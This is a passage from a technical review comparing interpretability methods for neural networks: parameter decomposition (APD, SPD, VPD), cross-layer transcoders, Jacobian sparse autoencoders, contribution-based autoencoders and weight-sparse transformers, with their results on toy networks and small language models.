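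By this standard, VPD's description is incomplete, as Bushnaq and colleagues concede, because a list of weights doesn't summarise how the subcomponents interact. An average position has 205 important subcomponents, which form 20,910 pairs. Using one bit per pair to record whether the two interact would take more than 14 times as many bits as naming the subcomponents. If few pairs interacted, a better code would need fewer bits, but it would still have to specify what each interaction does.

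A simple computation can also require a long list of weights. Suppose a layer copies 100 variables from one part of the activation vector to another. One sentence is enough to explain this, but the matrix has rank 100, so it takes 100 rank-one subcomponents when all the variables are in use. If the layer instead scrambled the variables arbitrarily, the explanation would be much longer, but VPD could still need the same number of subcomponents and weights.

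## Dictionary methods that make computation sparse

A list of the weights that matter on one input doesn't show how those weights interact. Some researchers try to simplify the interactions directly, but keep latents or neurons as their units. They look for latents with few connections between them, look for groups of neurons that act together on the output, or train networks to have few connections from the start. Sparse activations and sparse weights are therefore not the only options.

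### Following a computation through latents

Because a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, its latents can stand in for steps of the computation. But if several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new latent for it every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block of neurons and of every later block. If $a^{\ell}$ is the list of latents at layer $\ell$, the reconstructed output of the block there is

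$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the squared error of these outputs over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

Here $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the norm of the concatenated vectors that latent $i$ writes, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count when the active latents are strongly active. It favours having few active latents but doesn't penalise the connections between them.

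Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer language model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Replacing all of the 18-layer model's blocks of neurons with the largest dictionary trained on it left the most likely next token unchanged on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model predicted the next token incorrectly or with very high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

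To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy. They add the reconstruction errors back in as constants, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. These corrections make the copy's output match the original's exactly, whatever the latents are. The copy is useful because each latent's input becomes a sum in which every earlier latent contributes its strength times a fixed weight. For example, latents with strengths of 4 and 3 that connect to a later latent with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 contribute 2 and −0.6, for a total of 1.4. An attribution graph shows all these contributions.

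In one example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" connects to latents that promote its first letter in the right position, and these connect to latents that promote "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 percent, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

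The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain. VPD, by contrast, decomposes the query and key matrices that produce those patterns.

Another problem is that the dictionary may use different mechanisms from the model. Suppose one block computes feature B from feature A, and the next block computes C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent for each step, or a single latent that reads A and writes both B and C. If every vector has length 1, and $c$ and the latents' strengths are also 1, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$ for two latents and $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$ for one. The single latent has the lower penalty and can reconstruct both outputs perfectly, but its graph would show A producing C directly. Removing B from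 the original model would make C disappear, whereas according to the graph C would remain.

Ameisen and colleagues check for such differences by changing the original model's activations along a latent's direction and comparing the effects with the graph. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. They also examined the dictionary's weights independently of any prompt, which would be closer to describing a mechanism in general. Interference often made these weights harder to interpret, but they showed how the model adds small numbers.

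### Penalising the connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add the connections to the training objective. They train one autoencoder on the input $x$ of a block of neurons and another on its output $y$, and keep the original block between them. Both autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest latents. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of derivatives, in which $J_{ij}$ gives the rate at which output latent $i$ changes with input latent $j$. The loss is

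$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|.$$

The last term adds up the strengths of the connections, which encourages training to make most of them close to zero.

Suppose two input latents have strengths 3 and 1, and the block doubles the first and triples the second, giving the output (6, 3). An output dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) uses two latents and has two connections, of strengths 2 and 3. A dictionary with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) also uses two latents and reconstructs this output exactly, but each of its latents depends on both inputs. The absolute values in its Jacobian add up to 7.07, compared with 5 for the first dictionary. Ordinary autoencoder training does not favour either dictionary on this input, whereas the Jacobian term favours the one with fewer connections.

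Calculating every derivative would be impractical because, with 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the Jacobians have about a trillion entries. But if only 32 latents are active on each side, at most 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications, so training a pair of autoencoders takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

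The tests used Pythia models, a family of open language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, setting $\lambda$ to about 0.5 greatly reduced the number of strong connections and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The latents were about as easy for another language model to interpret as those of ordinary autoencoders. Much higher values of $\lambda$ damaged the reconstructions, mostly on the output side.

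A control experiment suggests that these sparse connections reflect something the model has learned. When Farnik and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random ones, the Jacobians were less sparse and the penalty increased their sparsity less. This check is useful because autoencoders got roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random transformers in earlier work they cite.

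Derivatives describe only small changes, which was also a weakness of L3D. To test whether derivatives predict larger changes, Farnik and colleagues reduced individual input latents by 1, when a typical active latent had a strength of about 2.5. For 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs of latents, the change in the output latent almost exactly matched the derivative. Many of these pairs probably had almost no connection, but it is still useful to know that a weak connection stays weak. The test changed one latent at a time and usually didn't remove it completely, so it is much weaker than VPD's requirement that the output be preserved when any combination of unimportant parts is removed.

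The Jacobian term also doesn't prevent feature splitting. If one latent is active on each side of a layer, an input uses only one connection, no matter how many latents the dictionaries contain. So the layer that multiplies a plane by a fixed matrix could still have a separate pair of latents for every input direction.

### Measuring what neurons do to the output

A strongly active neuron may have little effect on the output, or may work against it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore train sparse autoencoders on neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. They call this method CODEC. The simplest contribution they consider is a neuron's activation times the gradient of the output $y$:

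$$C_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of −0.4 contributes −2, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 6 contributes 3.

This formula has the same saturation problem as APD's attributions. For most experiments, Melander and colleagues instead used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. In the earlier softmax example, a single gradient gave 0.0005 for a component whose actual effect was 0.50. Averaging the gradient over ten steps as the token's lead grows from 0 to 10 points gives 0.37. With exact averaging, the contributions of a layer's neurons add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value.

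Melander and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier whose neurons are grouped into channels. The neurons in a channel detect the same pattern at different places in the image, so the researchers added up each channel's contributions to the score of the top class. They computed these channel totals for 50,000 images and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each image's list of totals, minimizing the squared error.

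Each of the autoencoder's directions is a mode, a group of channels that tend to contribute together. The latents give each mode's strength on an image, and a threshold sets weak latents to zero, so few modes are active on an image. At every layer the researchers examined, the contributions themselves are also sparser than the activations, meaning they are concentrated in fewer channels.

The autoencoders reconstructed contributions and activations about equally well, capturing an average of 85 and 84 percent of the variance, respectively. But across many classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did. For the class "black widow", removing 2 percent of a layer's channels, chosen from the two most relevant contribution modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

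The difference was more striking in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Modes based on activations tracked the classes more closely in some parts of the network than modes based on contributions. Yet when the researchers removed an activation mode's main dimensions from the residual stream in the deeper half of the network, accuracy fell more on other classes than on the class the mode tracked. They suggest that these dimensions represent the class but inhibit it. This supports Braun and colleagues' argument for starting from what a network does with its activations, although CODEC measures what the network does with them without decomposing weights.

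The same method can analyse models of biological networks. Melander and colleagues applied it to a small network that predicts how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes, and found groups of model neurons that drive particular cells at different times. Because the model's neurons closely match recordings from real ones, biologists could test these groupings in experiments. For language models, the team has only measured how long the contributions take to compute, and has not trained autoencoders on those contributions.

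### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid decomposition by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. At OpenAI, they trained the models on Python code to predict the next token, as usual for a language model, but after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four, a much milder restriction.

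This makes the whole network sparse, not just the part that acts on one input. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. To test the effect, Gao and colleagues devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other nodes, that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit from the network severely damaged performance on its task.

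The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, so it can be described in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections in total. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 serve different purposes.

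Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average and should make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than giving a plausible account of examples the model gets right.

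More complicated tasks give less tidy results. Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other uses. Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit by removing parts they considered redundant and rescaling others by hand. The remaining 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

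A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines single weights instead of task circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models. It treats sparse models as a place to develop methods for interpreting single weights until researchers find an interpretable basis for the parameters of dense models, which is the aim of parameter decomposition.

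### Cost, scale and practical use

Scale is the clearest argument for dictionary methods. Researchers have used cross-layer transcoders to trace computations in a commercial model, which is far larger than the four-layer language model used with VPD. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder can take considerable effort, but that researchers can then reuse it for any number of prompts. They add that simpler options, such as single-layer transcoders or even ordinary neurons, can still give useful graphs.

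The other dictionary methods need much less compute. For a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, a pair of Jacobian autoencoders took 72 minutes to train on a single consumer graphics card. Computing CODEC's contributions for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 took about four hours with integrated gradients, or 1.3 hours with a simpler formula, and each autoencoder then took three to seven minutes to train. On a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, computing the contributions for a 128-token text took about 0.7 seconds with the simpler formula and 8 seconds with integrated gradients, so a million texts would take about eight days with the former and three months with the latter.

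Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models and a website where users can explore them. Someone who wants to know how a model reached a particular answer can form a hypothesis from a graph and test it by changing the original model's activations. A prediction that holds is useful even if the dictionary's weights have no counterpart in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves credit activation-based methods with major advances in understanding what networks represent, although they report that VPD reconstructs their small model better than transcoders do at a given level of sparsity.

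Weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, have circuits that are unusually easy to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because today's chips multiply dense matrices much faster than sparse ones. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but the researchers have not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

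### What the parts add up to

Unlike parameter components, the parts that these methods produce don't add up to the weights of an existing network:

| Method | Parts | What they add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | vectors written by active latents | an approximate output for each block of neurons |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | active latents before and after a block | an approximate input and output for that block |
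| CODEC | contributions of neurons | the output, relative to a baseline |
| Weight-sparse transformer | single weights | exactly the weights of a new network |

Because a cross-layer transcoder lacks this sum, two different mechanisms can fit the same activations, as in the chain from A to C, and researchers can't tell from a graph which weights to change. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to edit a model precisely and to predict how it will behave on texts unlike those the researchers studied. Ameisen and colleagues would agree that a wrong mechanism is a defect, since they test for it and expect better methods to replace theirs. But they judge a graph by whether it predicts the effects of changes to the activations, so a dictionary whose graphs always did so would presumably satisfy them, whatever its weights were.

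Jacobian autoencoders keep the model's own weights between the two dictionaries, so they don't replace the block's computation. But they don't explain those weights. A strong connection shows that one latent affects another, but not which neurons or weights are responsible. Farnik and colleagues don't need the weights for their purpose, which is to find the few input features that produce each output feature. They acknowledge that the method handles only one block at a time and doesn't yet cover attention, and they invite further work on whether derivatives capture the structure that researchers care about.

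CODEC comes closest to having its own faithfulness requirement, because the contributions of all the neurons must account for the whole output. Its modes don't meet this requirement, since Melander and colleagues fitted them only to positive contributions and left inhibition for later work. Even a complete set of modes would explain the output for each input separately. Two networks with different weights could have the same contributions on every image in the sample, and CODEC would describe them identically. Melander and colleagues would probably not object, because they aim to explain how hidden neurons act together to produce an output.

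In a weight-sparse transformer, every nonzero weight is already a rank-one piece, and the pieces add up to the network, so they meet the sum requirement without further training. But this network is not the one that most people want to understand, and Gao and colleagues call having to train a new model a "critical disadvantage". They also concede that their circuits are not fully faithful even to the sparse model. They hold all the unused nodes at their average values at once, and in early tests, circuits did much worse when those nodes could take any of their normal values. VPD's masks impose a similarly strict test on its components.

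To connect sparse models to existing ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The four-layer dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but a bridge matches only activations, so even a perfect one would not show which of the dense model's weights perform the computation.

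## Tests on small networks with known mechanisms

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of an ordinary language model, so researchers first tested APD and SPD on small networks with tasks simple enough that they could predict which components a good method should find. Both methods largely found these components, and SPD made fewer errors. But one of the networks works differently from how its designers assumed, which weakens the evidence that the methods can recover computations in superposition.

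### Features stored in superposition

The simplest test uses the networks of Elhage and colleagues. Braun and colleagues decomposed the pentagon network and a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. For both, they expected one rank-one component per column of the weight matrix $W$.

They compared the components with the true columns in two ways. For each column of $W$, they found the component whose matching column points most nearly in the same direction, and took the cosine of the angle between the two. The average over all columns is the mean max cosine similarity, which is 1 if every direction is right. They then divided the length of each best match by the length of the true column and averaged the results. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated both measurements for SPD, and added two networks that have an extra identity matrix in the middle:

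| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD got the directions almost exactly right, since a cosine of 0.998 is an angle of less than four degrees. But its components were 11 percent too short in the small network and 6.5 percent too short in the larger one. The missing part of each column ended up in other components, because the components still added up to $W$.

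The pentagon network uses $W$ twice, so this shrinkage affects the output more. In the earlier example with only feature 2 present, the correct component gives a reading of 1 and an output of 0.69. If the only active component had 89.3 percent of the correct length, the reading would be 0.80 and the output would be 0.49.

SPD's lengths were within about 3 percent of the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to APD's simplicity loss, which rewards weaker components. SPD instead penalises causal importance, which can shrink without making the subcomponent weaker.

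High scores on these two measures don't prove that a method has separated the mechanisms. A single component equal to $W$ would score 1 on both, because each of its columns would match itself. For APD, one therefore also has to look at the components, and Braun and colleagues' plots show that each one corresponds to a different feature. SPD's scores are more informative, because all the columns of a rank-one subcomponent lie on one line through the origin. No two corners of the pentagon share such a line, so matching all five takes at least five subcomponents.

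### A mechanism that every input needs

The identity matrix makes the test harder because the network uses the whole matrix on almost every input. The two subcomponents that SPD found for the small identity matrix therefore form one rank-two mechanism. In the larger network, SPD found the expected 40 subcomponents for $W$ and 10 for an identity matrix of rank 10. APD failed to find the right components.

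For the identity matrix, the test can check only the number of subcomponents and whether they sum to the matrix. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane give a valid pair of subcomponents, and almost every input needs both. SPD's choice of directions is therefore arbitrary, and a researcher would have to recognise that the two subcomponents belong together.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

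Storing features involves little computation, so Braun and colleagues also designed a network that has to compute more functions than it has neurons. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of which are zero at any one time. Each input enters a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions along its own random direction, and the network reads each output from the same direction. A single layer of 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds to it. The network's task is to compute

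$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for every input. The residual stream already carries $x_i$ to the output, so the neurons only have to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

The obvious solution is to use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. The trained network achieved a lower loss, using several neurons for each function and sharing each neuron among several functions. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, although their experiments could not settle the question.

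To find which neurons compute a function, they multiplied each neuron's weight from input $i$ by its weight to output $i$. A neuron with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, contributes 0.2. When only $x_i$ is present and positive, the contributions of the neurons it activates add up to the slope of the neurons' output, which should be 1.

Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components instead of 100, because components often "die" during training, after which no input activates them. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons as the original network. The components were again too weak, mainly because of APD's quota.

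### Ablating half of the components

A component that matches one function could still affect others. To check for this, Braun and colleagues ablated a random half of the components, about 50, in two sets of runs. They kept the components for the inputs that were present in one set and ablated those components in the other.

They repeated this 10,000 times for a single input, $x_{42} = 1$. Ablating only unrelated components barely changed the output, while ablating the component for input 42 changed it substantially. The error on ordinary training inputs also stayed fairly low when the relevant components remained and rose sharply when they were ablated. Most components had therefore specialised in one function.

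But the errors formed two clusters, because some components also partly computed a second function. Suppose component A computes most of function 1, and component B computes the rest along with function 2. When only input 1 is present, the test always keeps A but ablates B about half the time, so the error is low in about half the runs and higher in the others. Braun and colleagues reported preliminary signs that better settings, a different loss or rank-one components could reduce the problem.

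SPD's training later included a check of this kind. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues credit Stefan Heimersheim with suggesting that they train on an early version of the random-ablation loss, which they had previously used only for validation. SPD's good performance under random ablation is therefore less independent evidence than APD's, because SPD is trained directly for it.

### Two answers for the same matrix

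Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to the same network and got a similar result for the matrix that feeds the neurons. SPD split it into 100 subcomponents, one per function, with less shrinkage than APD and no sign of any that also served a second function. The two methods gave different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the residual stream. APD had split it into about 100 pieces, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which were important even when only one input was present. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single mechanism of rank 50 that copies all the neurons' activity back into the stream.

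If only one input is present, APD's answer needs one piece of the output matrix, while SPD's can need up to 50, so counting active pieces would favour APD's answer. SPD probably rejects it for the same reason as in the linear layer with four aligned pieces. The input matrix reads from 100 directions in 1,000 dimensions, where they can be nearly perpendicular, so the pieces for absent inputs contribute almost nothing. The output matrix reads from only 50 neurons. The 100 activity patterns it receives can't all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions, so a piece that reads one pattern also responds to others. Switching such a piece back on changes the output, which SPD's random masks penalise and APD's quota does not.

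Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's answer was wrong because of a poorly chosen quota. They also say that SPD's answer reproduces the original computation more cleanly and agrees better with a then-unpublished theory of computation in superposition. But they had considered both answers possible before the experiment, so the right answer for this matrix was not really known in advance.

### Functions spread over several layers

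Braun and colleagues also divided the 50 neurons between two layers of 25. They gave APD 200 components, expecting about 100 to die. APD again found components that matched individual functions, and these used neurons in both layers, but more components represented two functions than in the single-layer network. The earlier result that limiting components to rank one reduced the spreading came from this two-layer network.

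SPD split the two input matrices into one component for each of the 100 functions. It again found one large mechanism in the output matrices, this time of rank 50 and spanning both layers. The input components used the right neurons but contributed slightly too much. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why, though they suspect their settings. They saw no such bias in a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, 17 per layer. In that network, SPD again found one component per function and a single mechanism for the output matrices, now of rank 51. APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers.

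These results show that SPD can find the pieces of a mechanism that spans several layers, but not that it can group them, because the researchers did the grouping themselves. They could do this easily by presenting one input at a time and seeing which subcomponents became important. For a language model, nobody has a list of separate functions to switch on one by one in this way.

### Sensitivity to settings

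APD worked on the pentagon network only when Braun and colleagues calculated the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original. This adjustment didn't help with other networks, and the network with 40 features was easier to decompose.

SPD needed less tuning than APD. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed the random starting point, SPD gave consistent results on the superposition networks but was more sensitive on the multi-layer networks. SPD drops the quota and the gradient attributions, and it also lets almost every subcomponent learn from every input. APD updated only the components it had selected for an input, so a component it wrongly left out had no direct way to recover on that input.

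SPD's results still depended on the coefficient of its importance-minimality loss. In theory, if training had no noise and inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output, the desired decomposition would be the best one for any coefficient above zero. But in the network with 100 functions, Bushnaq and colleagues found that when the coefficient was too low, a single input made many subcomponents of the input matrix important. When it was too high, the output matrix split into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50. Many of these had small importances for other functions, and the importances for their own functions fell far below 1, so the masked network reproduced the output badly.

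When the coefficient was too high, SPD split the output matrix into roughly as many pieces as APD did. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this splitting largely to negative masks, which make a subcomponent subtract what it would normally add. The masks became negative because SPD multiplied negative predictions of causal importance by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so that the predictor would still have a gradient to learn from. VPD applies this factor only when calculating gradients. The change removed most of the splitting, which supports the view that the 100 pieces were an artefact.

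Bushnaq and colleagues write that random ablations were enough in many toy settings but missed faults that showed up in language models. VPD's adversary fixes some of these faults but adds more hyperparameters. They advise that a new model usually requires adjusting six hyperparameters, of which the importance-minimality coefficient, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate typically need the most work.

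### Is compressed computation computation in superposition?

Braun and colleagues had assumed that the 50-neuron network beat the obvious solution because it shared its neurons among 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues dispute this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). One of them, Heimersheim, had also worked on APD.

Their explanation starts with the random directions in the residual stream. Two such directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical dot product of about 0.03, so each output also picks up a little of every other input that is present. The training labels don't contain these errors, so the neurons have to remove them as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, the neurons must produce

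$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where $M$ is a "mixing matrix" that contains the corrections for the overlaps between directions. Braun and colleagues had thought that the residual stream might help training along without being the source of the advantage.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training the neurons directly on the expression above, with different choices of $M$. A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an expected squared error of 0.083 per active input. This is half of 1/6, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ when $x$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The original network reaches about 0.06. Without the mixing matrix, the trained network no longer beat 0.083. As the researchers increased the mixing terms from zero, the loss fell almost linearly at first, then rose. Random mixing matrices unrelated to the residual stream produced a similar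 advantage.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing only helps training find a good solution, which would then work without mixing. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without it. Its loss immediately jumped to 0.083 or higher, which is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the mixing terms themselves.

A simplified example, which ignores the ReLU, shows how an extra task can make the problem easier. Suppose the output has to contain two independent signals, each of strength 1, but there is only one neuron. The neuron can supply one signal, which leaves a squared error of 1. If mixing changes the required strengths to 1.3 and 0.7, the neuron can supply the stronger signal and leave an error of only 0.49, even though the sum of the squared strengths has risen from 2 to 2.18. Something similar probably happens with 50 neurons and 100 directions. Bhagat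 and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read from and write to the 50 directions that the mixing matrix amplifies. Weights they constructed from the mixing matrix, without any training, also beat 0.083, though not by as much as the trained network.

They also explain why the solution had seemed not to depend on sparsity. There are two solutions. When each input was present less than about 5 percent of the time during training, the network spread its neurons over all 100 functions and produced about 70 percent of the correct response for each. When each input was present more than about 20 percent of the time, the network computed half the functions with one neuron each and approximated the rest with a constant. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity used to train it, so they didn't see that the two solutions behave differently when the sparsity changes.

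Bhagat and colleagues concede that they haven't fully worked out how the trained network operates, which is one reason for the "probably" in their title. But their experiments undermine the network's use as an example of computation in superposition. APD and SPD may still have split its weights correctly. Many inputs share neurons, and the ablation test showed that most components affect mainly one function. But the APD and SPD results on this network are no longer evidence that either method can recover separate nonlinear functions that a network has learned to compute in superposition.

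Comparing neuron contributions could not have revealed the problem, because it measures only how input $i$ affects output $i$, while the mixing matrix describes how each input affects the other outputs. A component could therefore match the original network perfectly on this measure even if it was also important for correcting errors in other outputs.

Results on the pentagon network and its larger counterpart are still good evidence that both methods can separate features stored in superposition, but these networks do little computation beyond storing features and reading them out. *Compressed Computation* also points out that compressed computation is hard to distinguish from computation in superposition in toy models whose hidden layer is narrower than the input.

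### How much the researchers knew beforehand

Bhagat and colleagues' result also shows that researchers can know a network's task without knowing its mechanisms. The researchers wrote the 100 functions themselves, but the network learned to lower its loss in a way they hadn't planned. The "ground truth" in these tests is therefore the experimenters' judgement about a network's natural parts, and some of these judgements are better supported than others.

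For the pentagon network, Braun and colleagues chose the five columns as the right answer because they have the properties that APD's losses reward. Finding the columns therefore shows that APD's training can satisfy its own criteria, but not that those criteria are right. The columns also have independent support, because the training data consist of five separate features and removing a column mainly affects one of them. The support is weaker for the output matrix of the network with 100 functions, because the researchers changed their minds about the right answer after seeing what SPD found.

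A stronger test would use a network whose workings researchers had established by other means before decomposing it. A modified version of the network with 100 functions now comes close. It has no residual connection, so there is no mixing to exploit, and its training minimises the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors much more relative to small ones. Suppose a network can either compute half its functions perfectly and be off by 1 on the rest, or be off by the same amount on all of them. With squared errors, the second option is better only if that amount is less than 0.71. With fourth powers, the threshold rises to 0.84.

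Trained in this way, the 50 neurons jointly compute all 100 functions. Each function has a "codeword" of five to seven neurons that respond strongly to its input, and each neuron belongs to several codewords. Copying the activity produced by one function's input onto another function's codeword neurons makes the second function's output the strongest. Given the codewords, three numbers are enough to build a network whose loss is only 13 percent higher than the trained network's. A more demanding test of APD, SPD and VPD could therefore check whether the pieces they find for each function in this network write to the neurons in that function's codeword.

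## Results on language models

Nobody has a list of codewords for a language model, so researchers have to judge its decomposition indirectly, by testing how well the important pieces reproduce the output, whether each piece responds to a recognisable kind of text, and how much the result changes when they repeat the training. Most of this evidence comes from the four-layer model that VPD decomposed, although SPD was applied to transformers before VPD was.

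### A copying circuit and two facts

SPD needed a change before it could handle text, because its importance predictors processed each position separately. Christensen and Smith, two independent researchers, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The predictors would have to assign both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what follows. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to the predictor so that it could use the rest of the text.

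The test used the small transformer mentioned earlier, which copies the token after a marker. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. Each input has 64 tokens, with the marker at a random position and again at the end. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and picks up the information that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head.

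SPD had 100 subcomponents available for each matrix but used only 16 in total, mostly where the expected circuit needs them:

| Matrix | Main position where subcomponents are active | Active there on average | Distinct subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | token after the first marker | 1 | 1 |
| First layer, key | first marker | 1 | 1 |
| First layer, value | first marker | 1 | 1 |
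| Second layer, query | final marker | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer, key | token after the first marker | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer, value | token after the first marker | 5.05 | 11 |

The last matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of the copied token, which can be any of 128. Christensen and Smith also found that SPD needed fewer pieces to match the model's output than a simpler method, which splits each matrix by singular value decomposition and keeps deleting the piece that matters least.

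The decomposition matches the second layer's attention pattern almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but matches the first layer's much less well, at 0.385. The first-layer mismatch may be harmless, because the answer doesn't depend on where most positions attend in that layer. But it shows that a decomposition can give the right output even when some intermediate steps differ from the original model's.

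For GPT-2 Small, Christensen and Smith used only the two sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99 percent reduction compared with the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues later described this work as covering a single layer. The reduction looks a little larger than it is, because an attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still moves information by attending equally to all positions.

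Three subcomponents in the first block of neurons stood out. Two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". That alone means little, since each name occurs in only one of the two sentences. The better evidence comes from editing the original model. If $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the directions a subcomponent reads from and writes to, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^\top.$$

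The edit made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on 100 unrelated facts. For Bryant, it worked best when it covered both the first and last names. Christensen and Smith suggest that this is because "Kobe" alone is enough to indicate basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only the step from the athlete to the sport.

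The edit removes everything the matrix does from $\hat{v}$ to $\hat{u}$, including what overlapping subcomponents contribute, so it tests a pair of directions rather than the exact subcomponent. The examples Christensen and Smith give from the set of 100 facts are about other people and places, so they don't show whether the edit also removed other facts about Bryant. They acknowledge that their evaluation is qualitative and specific to these tasks. They also didn't test adversarial ablations, which VPD introduced later.

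### Decomposing every layer of a small model

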